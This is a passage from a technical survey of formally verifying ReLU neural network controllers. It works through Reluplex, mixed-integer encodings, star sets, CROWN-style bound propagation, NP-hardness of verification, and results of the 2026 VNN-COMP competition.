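| 0 < x₁ ≤ 0.001 | first |
| x₁ > 0.001 | third |

A reader can see at once that the controller never takes the second action and that the other input, x₀, is irrelevant. The table's first two rows could also be merged, because both leaves give the same action. The tree separates them only because a neuron switches at the boundary between them.

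If the numbers of inputs, actions and layers are fixed, the tree grows polynomially with layer width. But the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the method suits controllers with few inputs. Chang and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, which has two inputs and involves rocking an underpowered car out of a valley, and on CartPole, which has four and involves balancing a pole on a cart. Every conversion took less than a minute, but the CartPole trees grew faster with network size.

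The tree is mainly useful for verification. A logical formula for the network needs an extra variable for every neuron, whereas the tree relates the action directly to the state. Chang and colleagues first tried to check a whole run at once. For MountainCar's one-neuron network, the solver exceeded its 60,000-second limit on runs longer than 38 steps, or 64 steps with the equivalent tree. For CartPole, it failed beyond 10 steps on every controller. They then computed the reachable states a step or two at a time, which is less precise but takes much less computation. This let them analyse 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. Using the tree made this analysis up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole, and the advantage increased with the number of layers. They used their own solver throughout and left a comparison with leading verifiers to future work,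 so it is unclear how much of the speed-up would remain with a better tool.

The tree and the network compute the same function, so a proof about one holds for the other. Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree and running the network, which chooses actions faster. The tree is less suited to reading than to verification, because each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold.

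Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama produced their small Pong tree differently, using a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate the network. VIPER runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains the next tree on the result, giving more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm. The designer can keep such a tree small, but it is a different controller from the network. An engineer who deploys the tree can properly audit it by reading it and proving things about it. But if the network remains the controller, those proofs don't carry over, and the tree may be misleading wherever the two disagree. Chang and colleagues note that imitations usually perform worse than the originals, and that how to measure an imitation's quality is an open problem.

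### Explanations that a verifier can check

Often an auditor only wants to know which inputs decided an action. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding a *sufficient* set of inputs. As long as these inputs keep their values, the controller is guaranteed to take the same action, whatever values the others have.

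The basic search starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether any values of the free inputs could change the action. If so, the search fixes the input it just released again. The inputs still fixed at the end form a minimal set, meaning no input can be dropped from it, but it may not be the smallest possible set. In a toy network whose three inputs all equal 1, the first two inputs form a minimal set, but the third is sufficient on its own.

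Over a run of several steps, the plant links the inputs at different steps. If some input never changes from one step to the next, fixing it once may settle every action that depends on it. Bassan and colleagues use such links without giving the verifier one copy of the network per step, which can make the problem exponentially harder. They work forward through the run. While all later inputs are still fixed, no later action can change before the current one does, so a single copy of the network is enough. To find the smallest sufficient set, they collect small groups of inputs that could change some action if altered. Every sufficient set must contain at least one input from each group, so the smallest set that does this is the answer.

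In GridWorld, one of the simulated navigation tests, a controller with eight inputs moves across a grid towards a target. A run lasts up to 14 steps, so it involves up to 112 input values. Explaining each step separately gave minimal sets of 34 input values on average. Taking the links between steps into account reduced this to 18, at about a second per run. The smallest sets averaged 7 values and took 39 seconds to find, and the method found them for 99.7% of the runs. A handful of input values can therefore be enough to force the whole sequence of actions.

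The guarantee matters because faster methods often get the answer wrong. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked two methods that estimate sufficient sets by sampling, using 100 images from each of three image-recognition tasks. In the best case, only 25% of a method's sets were sufficient. The paper also speeds up the guaranteed search by merging neurons that behave alike and bounding the resulting error. A set that suffices for the smaller network then provably suffices for the original. If the check fails because the smaller network is too crude, the method splits some neurons again and retries. This cut the search time by 36% to 56%, but explaining a traffic-sign image still took nearly three hours on average. Many controllers have continuous outputs, and the definition extends to them if "the same action" is replaced by "an action within a chosen distance".

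For controllers that steer by camera, a correct explanation in terms of pixels may not be helpful. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the input set readable. They train a second network to compress road images into a few numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They then divide the space of these numbers into polytopes, one for each kind of action, such as left turns. These polytopes are not the controller's linear regions. A verifier can check that the controller steers left for every image that the second network generates from the left-turn polytope. An engineer can understand that statement, but it covers only images that the second network can generate, and it doesn't explain how the controller reaches its decision.

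It is less clear whether any of this helps a person predict what a controller will do. Chu and colleagues judged their pictures by eye, and the work on sufficient sets rates an explanation by its size, on the assumption that smaller sets are more meaningful. None of these experiments tested prediction directly by giving people an explanation, asking them to predict the action in new states, and comparing them with people who had no explanation. Sufficient sets might do poorly in such a test. If a distance reading of 0.40 metres is part of a sufficient set for "turn left", the guarantee does not cover a state in which the reading is 0.41. A region's formula gives the action throughout the region, but to use it on an ACAS Xu network, a person would first have to check up to 300 inequalities to see whether it applies.

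## How can a property be proved for every input, and how hard is that?

Within one linear region, proving a property is easy, because a linear program finds the largest or smallest value that the region's formula takes. Repeating this for every region gives a complete verifier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, write out such an algorithm and bound its running time by

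n^(h·d)

times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where n is the number of neurons in the widest layer, h is the number of hidden layers and d is the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, that is 50^(6·5) = 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Practical exact methods try to settle many regions at once. The toy controller from earlier is a convenient test for them:

force = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

The property to prove is that the controller never pushes harder than 2 (force ≥ −2) for any x from −1 to 3.

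### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm corrects those one at a time until every value is within its bounds or it finds one that no change can correct.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for its weighted sum and y for its output, and lets y = ReLU(z) be temporarily false as well. It then searches for a violation of the property as follows:

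1. If some value is outside its bounds, repair it as simplex would.
2. If all values are within their bounds but some neuron has y ≠ ReLU(z), change y or z so that they agree. This may push another value out of bounds, so go back to step 1.
3. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each.
4. Stop with a counterexample once everything holds, or with a proof once every case has failed.

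Katz and colleagues illustrate this on the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), by asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two neurons, so Reluplex raises one of them to 0.5 as well. A ReLU can't output 0.5 when its weighted sum is 0, so Reluplex also raises that neuron's sum to 0.5. This sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5, and the other neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 shows that the answer is yes, and Reluplex found it without any splits.

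A proof has to exclude every possibility, and here Reluplex gains most from tightening bounds as it goes. Suppose it looks for an input on which the toy controller's force is −2.1 or lower. The second neuron's output can't be negative, so the first neuron's output must be at least 1.05. A neuron with a positive output is on, so x is also at least 1.05. The second neuron's sum, x − 1, is then at least 0.05, and that neuron is on too. But with both neurons on, the force is exactly −2. This contradiction rules out a force of −2.1, again without a split. (The margin of 0.1 is there because the method works with ≤ rather than <. Any positive margin would do.)

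When bounds contradict each other after several nested splits, Reluplex can identify which split caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight, Reluplex discards the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

Reluplex was a large advance in 2017. Katz and colleagues first tested four general-purpose logic solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each. It then proved property 3, which concerns an intruder straight ahead, in an average of about 11 minutes per network. Proving property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, took four and a half days in total for 41 networks.

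Some of the properties were false. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, and the plan was to retrain the network. A counterexample can therefore reveal a mistake in either the property or the controller, and an engineer has to determine which.

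Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that these checks raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Katz and others later rebuilt Reluplex as Marabou, which also accepts piecewise-linear activation functions other than ReLU.

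### The mixed-integer encoding

An alternative is to translate the whole problem into a form that general optimisation software already handles. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The translation starts from a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each neuron's weighted sum z, which bound propagation supplies. If L ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If U ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. An unstable neuron, with L < 0 < U, gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

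y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ U·a

y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and since y ≥ 0, z can't be negative. The third inequality becomes y ≤ U, which is true anyway. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and since y ≥ z, z can't be positive. The last inequality becomes y ≤ z − L, which is true anyway.

So a is an on-off switch, and the solver cannot set it wrongly. If z = 2 and a = 0, y would have to be at most 0 and at least 2. Both settings are possible only at z = 0, where both give y = 0. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes an equivalent encoding and points out that it needs finite bounds for every neuron, which in general exist only if every input is bounded. Sensors have limited ranges, so this is rarely a problem for a controller.

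A solver usually begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. In the toy controller, the first neuron has L = −1 and U = 3. With its switch relaxed, the neuron's output at x = 1 can be as high as 1.5 instead of 1, which would allow a force of −3. This bound is too loose to prove the property, so the solver tries both settings of that switch. These two cases are enough, even though the property spans three linear regions. With a = 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the force can't be negative. With a = 1, its output is x, and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − 1 on the second neuron keep the force at −2 or above even though the second switch is still relaxed.

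The solver needs more splits when the bounds L and U are loose. At z = 0, the relaxed output of the first neuron can reach 0.75, but with bounds of −10 and 30 it could reach 7.5. In the tests of Katz and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three of the eight problems within about a second but ran out of time on every problem that required splitting. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still uses the encoding for smaller networks after computing tight bounds by other means, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

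### Star sets

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers search for one bad input. Reachability methods instead compute the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. A star set is a convenient way to store such a set. It represents the value of every neuron in the current layer as an affine function of variables constrained by linear inequalities. If those variables are the network's inputs, each star set also identifies the inputs it came from.

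A weighted sum changes only the affine functions. At a ReLU, the method uses linear programs to check whether the neuron can be on at some points in the set and off at others. If it can, the method splits the set in two. It adds the inequality z ≥ 0 to one part, where z is the neuron's input, and keeps the value z there. It adds z ≤ 0 to the other part and replaces the value with zero.

For the toy controller, the starting set is the interval from −1 to 3. The first neuron cuts it at 0. In the left part, x − 1 is always negative, so the second neuron needs no cut. In the right part, it cuts at 1. Three sets come out:

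| Inputs covered | Force | Range of the force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −2x | −2 to 0 |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −2 | −2 |

No force in the table is below −2, which proves the property. If the limit had been 1 instead of 2, the table would show the property failing for every x above 0.5. An engineer can use this full range more easily than a single counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV, a star-set tool that can construct the complete set of violating inputs in this way.

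However, every unstable neuron can double the number of sets. The sets don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them in parallel, but the number of sets can still outgrow the processors. NNV therefore first computes looser sets that enclose the true ones, and does the exact computation only if the looser sets fail to prove the property. A similar tool, nnenum, also uses several levels of approximation and is still complete.

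### Why no known method is fast on every network

All these methods split on unstable neurons, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, so we should expect similar worst-case growth from any complete verifier.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every question in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

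Verification means deciding whether any input in the given set violates the property. The activation pattern of a violating input can serve as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange point out that every neuron is linear once the pattern is known, so one linear program can check the certificate.

To show that the question is among the hardest in NP, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and each statement is a variable or its negation. Can all the clauses be true at once? For example:

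(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

Let the network have one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. Add up the three values in a clause to get s, and compute

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

If at least one statement is true, then s is at least 1, so the ReLU is off and c = 1. If all three are false, then s = 0 and c = 0.

This works only if the inputs really are 0 or 1, and linear inequalities can't demand that. At the point where every input is ½, each clause has s = 1.5 and passes, so every formula would appear to have a solution. One more term per variable closes the gap:

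b = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

Up to x = ½ the ReLU is off and b = x. From there on b = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. So b rises to ½ and falls back, and within the range from 0 to 1 it is zero only at the two ends. (It is half the function T that served earlier to fold a line.)

The network's single output is the sum of all the b terms and a 1 − c term for each clause. None of these terms can be negative, so the output is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

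| x₁, x₂, x₃ | c for the first clause | c for the second clause | Sum of the b terms | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1½ |

A complete verifier cannot prove that this network's output is positive for all inputs between 0 and 1. It will instead return a counterexample such as (1, 0, 0), which is a solution of the formula, with x₁ true and the other variables false. If the formula had no solution, the verifier would return a proof. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP.

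(The proof that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 had a flaw at this very point. Their version of the b term was meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1, but it let through everything in between. Sälzer and Lange's replacement is the same as b apart from its sign. They also supplied a missing step in the argument that the problem belongs to NP.)

### Small networks and few inputs do not help in general

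With n variables and m clauses, the network in this construction needs only one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLU neurons and a single output. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for such networks. It also remains NP-hard if the weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative).

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any input set that has some volume. According to the 2025 paper by Froese and colleagues, even approximating a network's largest output to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Computing its Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input, is also NP-hard. This constant matters to control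 engineers because it limits how much a sensor error can change the action.

Controllers often have few inputs, and if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, going through all the regions takes polynomial time. But the exponent is the product of those two numbers, which gives 50³⁰ for ACAS Xu. An algorithm would scale better if the number of inputs only multiplied the running time by some factor and did not affect the exponent. Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that verification has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most researchers doubt. They also showed that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the network may have any number of layers. This is less surprising given the folding construction, in which each extra layer doubled the number of pieces on a line.

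### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be, so complexity theorists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get more specific lower bounds. It states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n, so no algorithm can do it in 2^o(n) steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013), who introduced it, chose "hypothesis" over "conjecture" because they were agnostic about its truth.

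It is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their complexity theory blog. By the account of Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Several published lower bounds for ReLU networks therefore lose their support:

- For a fixed number of layers, any verifier needs time of at least about n to the power of a constant times the number of inputs. This was the basis for saying that going through the regions one by one is essentially optimal.
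- For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must likewise grow in proportion to the number of layers.
- Deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes time exponential in the number of neurons.

These statements might still be true, but nobody has a proof of them that rests on an assumption of this kind that hasn't been refuted. Losing a lower bound doesn't produce a faster verifier either. The hypothesis implied that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one argument for that claim but doesn't contradict it.

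The NP-hardness result still holds, because the translation from 3-SAT assumes nothing about how long 3-SAT takes to solve. The new algorithm is also far from polynomial. At a million variables, √log n is about 3.7 (with natural logarithms), so the exponent is still more than a quarter of n, ignoring constants that the rough formula omits.

### Why a given controller may still be easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst networks of each size, as the size grows without limit. An auditor has one network, whose weights were not chosen to encode a logic problem, so it may be easier to verify than the worst case.

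In experiments, Reluplex proved property 3 with about 1,240 splits per ACAS Xu network, although each network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

The unstable neurons are the ones that count. If there are k of them, at most 2^k linear programs decide the property, however large the rest of the network is. The number k depends on the input set as much as on the network, since a larger set can only leave more neurons unstable. In one test, Katz and colleagues took a single input to an ACAS Xu network and asked whether the advisory stays the same when every input value may shift by up to δ. Reluplex proved that it does for each δ they tried, but the time rose steeply:

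| δ | Time for the proof (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

The network and the question are the same in every row, but the last proof took over 2,000 times as long as the first. An auditor can therefore save time by splitting a large input set into smaller ones and proving the property on each, as long as there are not too many inputs to split along.

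Verifying a controller with 20 ReLU neurons takes at most about a million small linear programs, which an ordinary computer can manage whatever the weights are. There is no such guarantee at 300 neurons. Reluplex timed out on an ordinarily trained network when checking property 7, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues attributed the timeout to the large set of inputs and the particular network. They could not have used complexity theory to predict that this property would be the difficult one.

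## How do verifiers handle larger networks, and how large can they go?

Exact methods slow down when they have to split on many neurons. Verifiers for larger networks therefore start with approximate bounds that are quick to compute, and split only where those bounds are too loose to prove the property. The best run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound thousands of cases at once.

The toy controller is small enough to work through by hand:

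u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

This time the property to prove is u ≥ −2 for every x from −1 to 2. The true minimum of u is exactly −2, so even a slightly loose lower bound won't prove the property.

### Carrying intervals through the network

The simplest form of bound propagation gives every quantity a lowest and a highest value and carries those two numbers forward, layer by layer:

- x lies between −1 and 2, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
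- x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- u is therefore at least −2·2 + 2·0 = −4.

The bound is correct but useless here. It combines the largest output of one neuron, which needs x = 2, with the smallest output of the other, which needs x ≤ 1, and no single x gives both. The intervals don't record which x produced each value, and in a deep network this kind of information can be lost again at every layer.

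### Carrying lines instead

A method called CROWN keeps track of x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. Its output can't rise above the line that joins the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

It also can't fall below a line through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

A stable neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.

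The toy controller multiplies ReLU(x) by −2, so a lower bound on u needs an upper bound on ReLU(x). With L = −1 and U = 2, that is (2/3)(x + 1). The controller multiplies ReLU(x − 1) by +2, so that neuron needs a lower bound, α(x − 1). Together they give

u ≥ −(4/3)(x + 1) + 2α(x − 1)

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at one end of the range:

| Slope α | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 2 | Bound on u |
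| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1/3 | −4/3 | −10/3 | −10/3 |
| 2/3 | −8/3 | −8/3 | −8/3 |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Slopes of 0 and 1 give no better bounds than intervals, while a slope of 2/3 gives the best bound. Every slope in the table gives a correct bound, so a verifier can search for a good one without risking soundness. The α-CROWN version of the method does this by gradient ascent, adjusting all the slopes in a network in small steps that raise the final bound.

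No choice of the slope α can prove a lower bound of −2 here, because at x = 1 the term with α vanishes and the upper line for ReLU(x) is at 4/3 instead of the true value of 1. That error alone lowers the bound to −8/3.

In a network with many layers, the calculation runs backwards from the output. Li and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
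2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the output, use the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Substitute the formula that gives each weighted sum in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smallest.

One such pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient during training. The lines also require L and U for each neuron, which the verifier can find by running the same procedure with that neuron in place of the output.

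### Zonotopes

The other main relaxation works forwards and encloses the whole set of outputs. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. For the toy controller, the set of inputs is

x = 0.5 + 1.5e₁

where e₁ is such a number. A weighted sum of expressions like this has the same form, so the linear part of a layer causes no loss. At an unstable ReLU, the usual method encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new unknown for the position between them:

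ReLU(x) = (2/3)x + 1/3 + (1/3)e₂

ReLU(x − 1) = (1/3)x + (1/3)e₃

Putting these into the controller gives

u = −(2/3)x − 2/3 − (2/3)e₂ + (2/3)e₃

which is at least −10/3. This matches the row for α = 1/3 in the table, and for a good reason: the lower line now has to be parallel to the upper one, whose slope for that neuron is 1/3. A zonotope is therefore looser here than lines with the best slopes. In exchange, a single forward pass gives an enclosure that the verifier can check against any number of output properties. Both neurons' formulas also contain x, and so e₁, which preserves part of the connection that intervals lose.

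The verifiers PyRAT and CORA rely mainly on zonotopes, according to their developers' descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues. CORA processes them in batches on a GPU.

### Branch and bound

None of these bounds reaches −2, so the verifier has to split. Take the neuron that computes ReLU(x):

- If it is off, x is at most 0. The other neuron is then off too, and u = 0.
- If it is on, ReLU(x) = x, so u ≥ −2x + 2α(x − 1). With α = 1, the right-hand side is −2 for every x.

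Both cases satisfy the property, which completes the proof. The neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) is still unstable in the "on" case, but the verifier doesn't need to split on it because one well-chosen line is enough to prove that case.

Branch and bound repeats this pattern on a large scale. It bounds each case, discards those whose bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. For a ReLU network, it must end by the time it has split every unstable neuron, because each remaining case is then linear.

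Halving the range of an input works too. If the verifier cuts the toy controller's input range at x = 0.5, the upper line for ReLU(x) becomes flatter on the left half and gives u ≥ −1. On the right half that neuron is always on, and the bound is again −2. Li and colleagues recommend splitting inputs for control problems. The verifier can halve the input with the widest range, or it can multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the final bound and halve the input with the largest product. Splitting inputs suits a controller with five inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little. Verifiers of large image networks therefore usually split neurons instead.

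Splitting a neuron does create a difficulty that the toy controller hides. With one input, "the neuron is on" simply shortens the range of x. With more inputs, the condition usually cuts the box of inputs at a slant, and the backward pass can only minimise over a box. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers. To see how, take two inputs x and y, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that an earlier split has added the condition x − y ≥ 0. Suppose also that the backward pass has reduced the lower bound on the output to 2x − y. Over the whole box this can be as low as −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, but the split has excluded that point. Since x − y is never negative, subtracting any non-negative multiple of it can only lower the expression:

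2x − y ≥ 2x − y − β(x − y) for any β ≥ 0

With β = 1 the right-hand side is x, so the bound improves from −3 to −1, the true minimum under the condition.

β-CROWN attaches a multiplier like this to every split neuron and improves all of them by gradient ascent, together with the slopes. A poor choice of β makes the bound looser but never wrong. The multipliers also help with splits that contradict each other. Such a case contains no inputs at all, but a verifier that ignores the conditions may go on splitting it, whereas raising the multipliers can often push the bound high enough to close it.

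Earlier verifiers handled split conditions by solving a linear program for each case, which is slow and hard to run on a GPU. On a standard set of image-recognition problems, Wang and colleagues found that branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these parts. On a typical control problem, it first searches for a counterexample, using gradients to move many trial inputs towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds without splitting. It starts branch and bound only if those bounds don't prove the property, and continues until it has settled every case or run out of time.

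### Why unstable neurons matter more than parameters

Doubling the number of parameters (weights and biases) roughly doubles the time one bounding pass takes. Each unstable neuron can double the number of passes the verifier needs. Unstable neurons are also the only source of looseness in the bounds, since everything else in a ReLU network is linear.

It is easy to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and outputs z. Now replace it with

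2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

This also equals z, but both of its neurons switch at z = 2. It replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones and adds a few parameters.

The relusplitter problem set in the 2026 verification competition includes both original networks and versions that its proposers rewrote in a similar way to destabilise stable neurons. The two best tools solved all 120 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that optimises slopes but never splits, proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. These totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

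Networks of the same size can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Kaulen, who proposed another set of problems for the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Two of the classifiers had the same wide architecture and training images, but he had trained them to withstand different amounts of change to the pixels. The verifier timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 properties for the classifier trained for small changes, but on only 132 for the one trained for changes four times as large, even though its properties also covered the larger changes. The second classifier was much less accurate, at 58% instead of 85%. The number of parameters can't explain the tenfold difference in timeouts, and Kaulen did not report how many neurons were unstable.

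A large number of unstable neurons doesn't always mean a long proof either. The competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, much like the construction that proves verification NP-complete. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and the clause neurons start out unstable. Four tools solved every problem within the limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

### The 2026 competition

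The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, each problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points for it and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts for as much as one of 1,080. Tools get no extra points for answering before the time limit. Wrong answers are heavily penalised. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the largest benchmark but scored zero on it because it gave 86 wrong answers.

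Three of the benchmarks concern control:

- *acasxu* contains the ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.
- *cersyve* tests safety certificates, which are networks meant to mark out a set of states that the controlled system never leaves. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the plant in one network.
- *lsnc_relu* tests whether a neural controller stabilises a small flying robot, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A ReLU network stands in for the robot's dynamics, and another function, which resembles energy, has to decrease at every step.

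The table gives each tool's total score and its results on these benchmarks, as proofs / counterexamples / unsolved. "Unsolved" covers timeouts, crashes, "unknown" answers and wrong answers, which the published results do not always count separately. A dash means the tool did not enter or solved nothing.

| Place | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | acasxu (186) | cersyve (12) | lsnc_relu (80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
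| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 0 | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 6 / 6 / 0 | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 5 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 8 / 72 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 139 / 44 / 3 | 6 / 6 / 0 | – |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 130 / 47 / 9 | 1 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 9 / 71 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 137 / 47 / 2 | 5 / 6 / 1 | – |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 133 / 46 / 7 | – | – |
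| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 80 / 38 / 68 | 0 / 6 / 6 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 54 / 38 / 94 | 0 / 6 / 6 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 132 / 46 / 8 | 3 / 6 / 3 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 139 / 44 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 9 | – |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 115 / 42 / 29 | 0 / 6 / 6 | – |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 85 / 0 / 101 | 0 / 0 / 12 | – |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem. Reluplex needed days for property 1 alone, whereas α,β-CROWN now solves most problems in less than three seconds. Part of this speedup comes from better hardware. The benchmark is now too easy to distinguish between the leading tools.

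SuperSimple's results show how much these proofs depend on splitting. Without it, the tool proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and none of the 6 true properties in cersyve. Finding mistakes in bad cersyve certificates was much easier than proving good ones correct. SuperSimple and most of the other tools found all 6 counterexamples.

On lsnc_relu, only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved anything. They took roughly 10 to 16 seconds per proof, and the time limit was a little under 30 seconds, so some of the other tools might have succeeded with more time. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and six others, which may have helped it prepare. Preparation can't be the whole explanation, because vibecheck also solved every problem and was faster on the proofs.

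Vibecheck was new in 2026. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the methods described so far: bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU. It scored within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck in the main track.

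Far fewer tools competed the year before, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won then too, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. α,β-CROWN's developers had just added a step that discards parts of a case that can't contain a violation. They say this cut the running time on stability problems for neural controllers by more than half.

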